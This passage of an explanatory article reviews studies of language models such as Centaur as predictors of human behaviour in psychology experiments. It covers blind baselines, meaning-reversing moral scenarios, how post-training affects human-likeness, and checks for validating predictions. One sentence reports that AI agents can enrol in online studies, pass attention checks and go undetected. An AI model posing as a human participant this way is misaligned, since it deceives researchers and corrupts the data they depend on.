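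Centaur also did well on experiments it hadn't trained on. It had learned from a game about spaceships looking for treasure, and when the same game was about magic carpets, it predicted people's choices better than Llama and a specialised model did. When it played a whole session by itself, it reproduced some of the variety among people. In one game, some of its simulated players planned ahead, some repeated whatever had earned a reward, and others mixed the two.

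Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, in effect ran a blind baseline on four of the experiments. They removed the instructions or replaced them with an order to always press J, and Centaur still predicted choices better than the specialised models in all four. When they removed everything except the participants' key presses, it still did better in two. They conclude that Centaur relies on statistical patterns in the responses and doesn't truly understand the instructions.

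Using such patterns can be reasonable in a forecast. People often repeat or alternate their choices, so their earlier choices are evidence about the next one. Ignoring the instruction to press J was also sensible, because the record showed that the participant wasn't obeying it. Centaur did best with the full instructions, so it made some use of them. But the result means its scores can't show that it would respond correctly to new instructions, which it would need to do to replace human participants.

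Other critics reject the claim that Centaur is a model of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that it models behaviour without cognition, which need not matter to someone who only wants a forecast. Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues' objection does affect forecasts, because they found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*.

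### When a small change reverses the meaning

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, tested Centaur and three other text models on 30 short moral scenarios. They rewrote each one so that a few changed words, or even a single letter, changed its meaning. They then had 374 people rate either the original or the rewritten scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). These are three of the scenarios:

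| Original | Rewritten | People's rating | GPT-4o-mini's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | To shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats | To kill rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully convicted prisoners | Rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |

On the original scenarios, every model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher. On the rewritten scenarios, the correlations fell to 0.46 for GPT-3.5, 0.53 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.61 for Centaur and 0.64 for the Llama model Centaur was built from. Training on human choices therefore gave Centaur no clear advantage over Llama here. From the original to the rewritten scenarios, people's ratings changed by 2.2 points on average, Centaur's by 1.25 and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42.

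Random variation in people's ratings can't explain the drop, because each version had well over a hundred raters. But the researchers wrote the scenarios to expose this weakness, and some are absurd, such as one about an elderly mosquito missing a lift. The study shows that near-perfect agreement on familiar questions can disappear when the meaning changes, but not how often ordinary rewording would mislead a current model.

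### Does training a model to be helpful make it less like people?

Developers first train a base model to continue text, much of it written by people. They then post-train it to be an assistant that follows instructions and answers correctly. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) compared models before and after post-training, using Psych-201, a larger collection of written experiments with about 208,000 participants.

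Base models predicted people's responses better than their post-trained versions did in almost every comparison. The average loss from post-training was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models extended to process images. But the loss has grown in newer models, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The experiments used text, so the figure for image models doesn't show how well they predict people's reactions to pictures.

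Binz and colleagues think pretraining and post-training have conflicting aims. A base model learns people's mental shortcuts and biases from the text they write. Post-training then rewards correct answers, which may overwrite what the model learned about human mistakes. Predictions of people's behaviour worsened most in experiments on reasoning and language, as expected under this explanation. Greater certainty in post-trained models could explain only part of the decline, because their most probable answer also matched people's less often.

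Post-training doesn't always have this effect. Centaur was trained further to predict human choices, and it outperformed its base model on new tasks by 0.28 standard deviations. The effect depends on whether the training rewards the correct answer or the answer people give.

The effect also depends on the situation. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models on 10,050 human decisions in games with several rounds, such as bargaining. The base model predicted people better in 213 of 235 comparisons. In games played only once, however, the post-trained models won about four times as often, and in choices between gambles about twice as often. (They may still expect people to be too rational, as GPT-4o did.)

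Shapira and colleagues explain that post-training makes a model predict the behaviour people approve of. This works reasonably well for a single decision, but over several rounds people retaliate, return favours and otherwise react to earlier moves. A post-trained model may therefore predict someone's opening offer well but their response to an insulting counter-offer badly.

Describing a person to a model does little to help it predict that person's responses. When Binz and colleagues added details such as a participant's age, nationality and education, predictions of individual responses hardly changed. *Telling Is Not Seeing* (2026) reports that written personas rarely make VLMs answer like the people they describe.

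### Checks before using a prediction

The first check is to collect fresh human data from the setting where the prediction will be used. Such data showed that Gemini's video ratings were 0.85 points too low, so a researcher could add 0.85 to its average for similar videos. Hullman, Broska and Sun (2026) explain in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that statistical corrections of this kind can support valid conclusions under explicit assumptions, whereas improving the prompt until the answers look human offers no such guarantee.

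A correction that works for an average may not work for other measures. For example, adding 0.85 to every rating wouldn't correct Gemini's understatement of the difference between men and women. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) therefore recommends using corrected estimates only for averages, and only after testing them against human data. It doesn't endorse simulating individuals.

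The human and model data also have to come from the same version of the task. Fernandez and colleagues took their human scores from earlier studies, so some gaps between people and models may be due to differences between the experiments. They also warn that AI agents can now sign up for online studies and pass the attention checks. Researchers couldn't detect these agents by asking moral questions, since the models shared people's preference for saving more lives.

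A blind baseline, which withholds part of the input, shows how much a model's predictions depend on that part. Centaur predicted behaviour well even without the instructions, so a researcher who wants to test new instructions should first remove them and see how much the predictions change. For predictions about individuals, the equivalent is to shuffle the profiles, which showed that Qwen's predictions depended little on them.

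Rewording a prompt can test a model's predictions in two ways. The prediction should stay the same if the meaning does, but the models in the accident study changed theirs. When the rewording changes the meaning, the prediction should change as people's responses do, and GPT-4o-mini's did not in the case of the elder's beard. Lin (2025), in *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators*, also recommends using new questions that can't have been in the training data and comparing base models with post-trained ones.

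The spread of the predictions needs checking as well as their average, because models can match the human average reasonably well while varying less than people do. *CogGym* (2026) asked models the same questions repeatedly and compared the variation in their answers with the variation among people. GPT-5.2 showed 72% of the human variation, Gemini 3.1 Pro 38% and a Claude Opus model 10%. Qwen2.5-VL-32B's answers to the Watanabe illusion were also narrow, with about a quarter of the human spread.

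*Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) points out that a model's repeated answers to a question vary randomly around a single judgement, while people's answers differ because they interpret the question differently. CogGym therefore favours asking the model directly how people's answers will be distributed, rather than sampling it repeatedly. For the hospital problem, a good forecast would be that about 56% of students will say "about the same" and 22% will choose each hospital.
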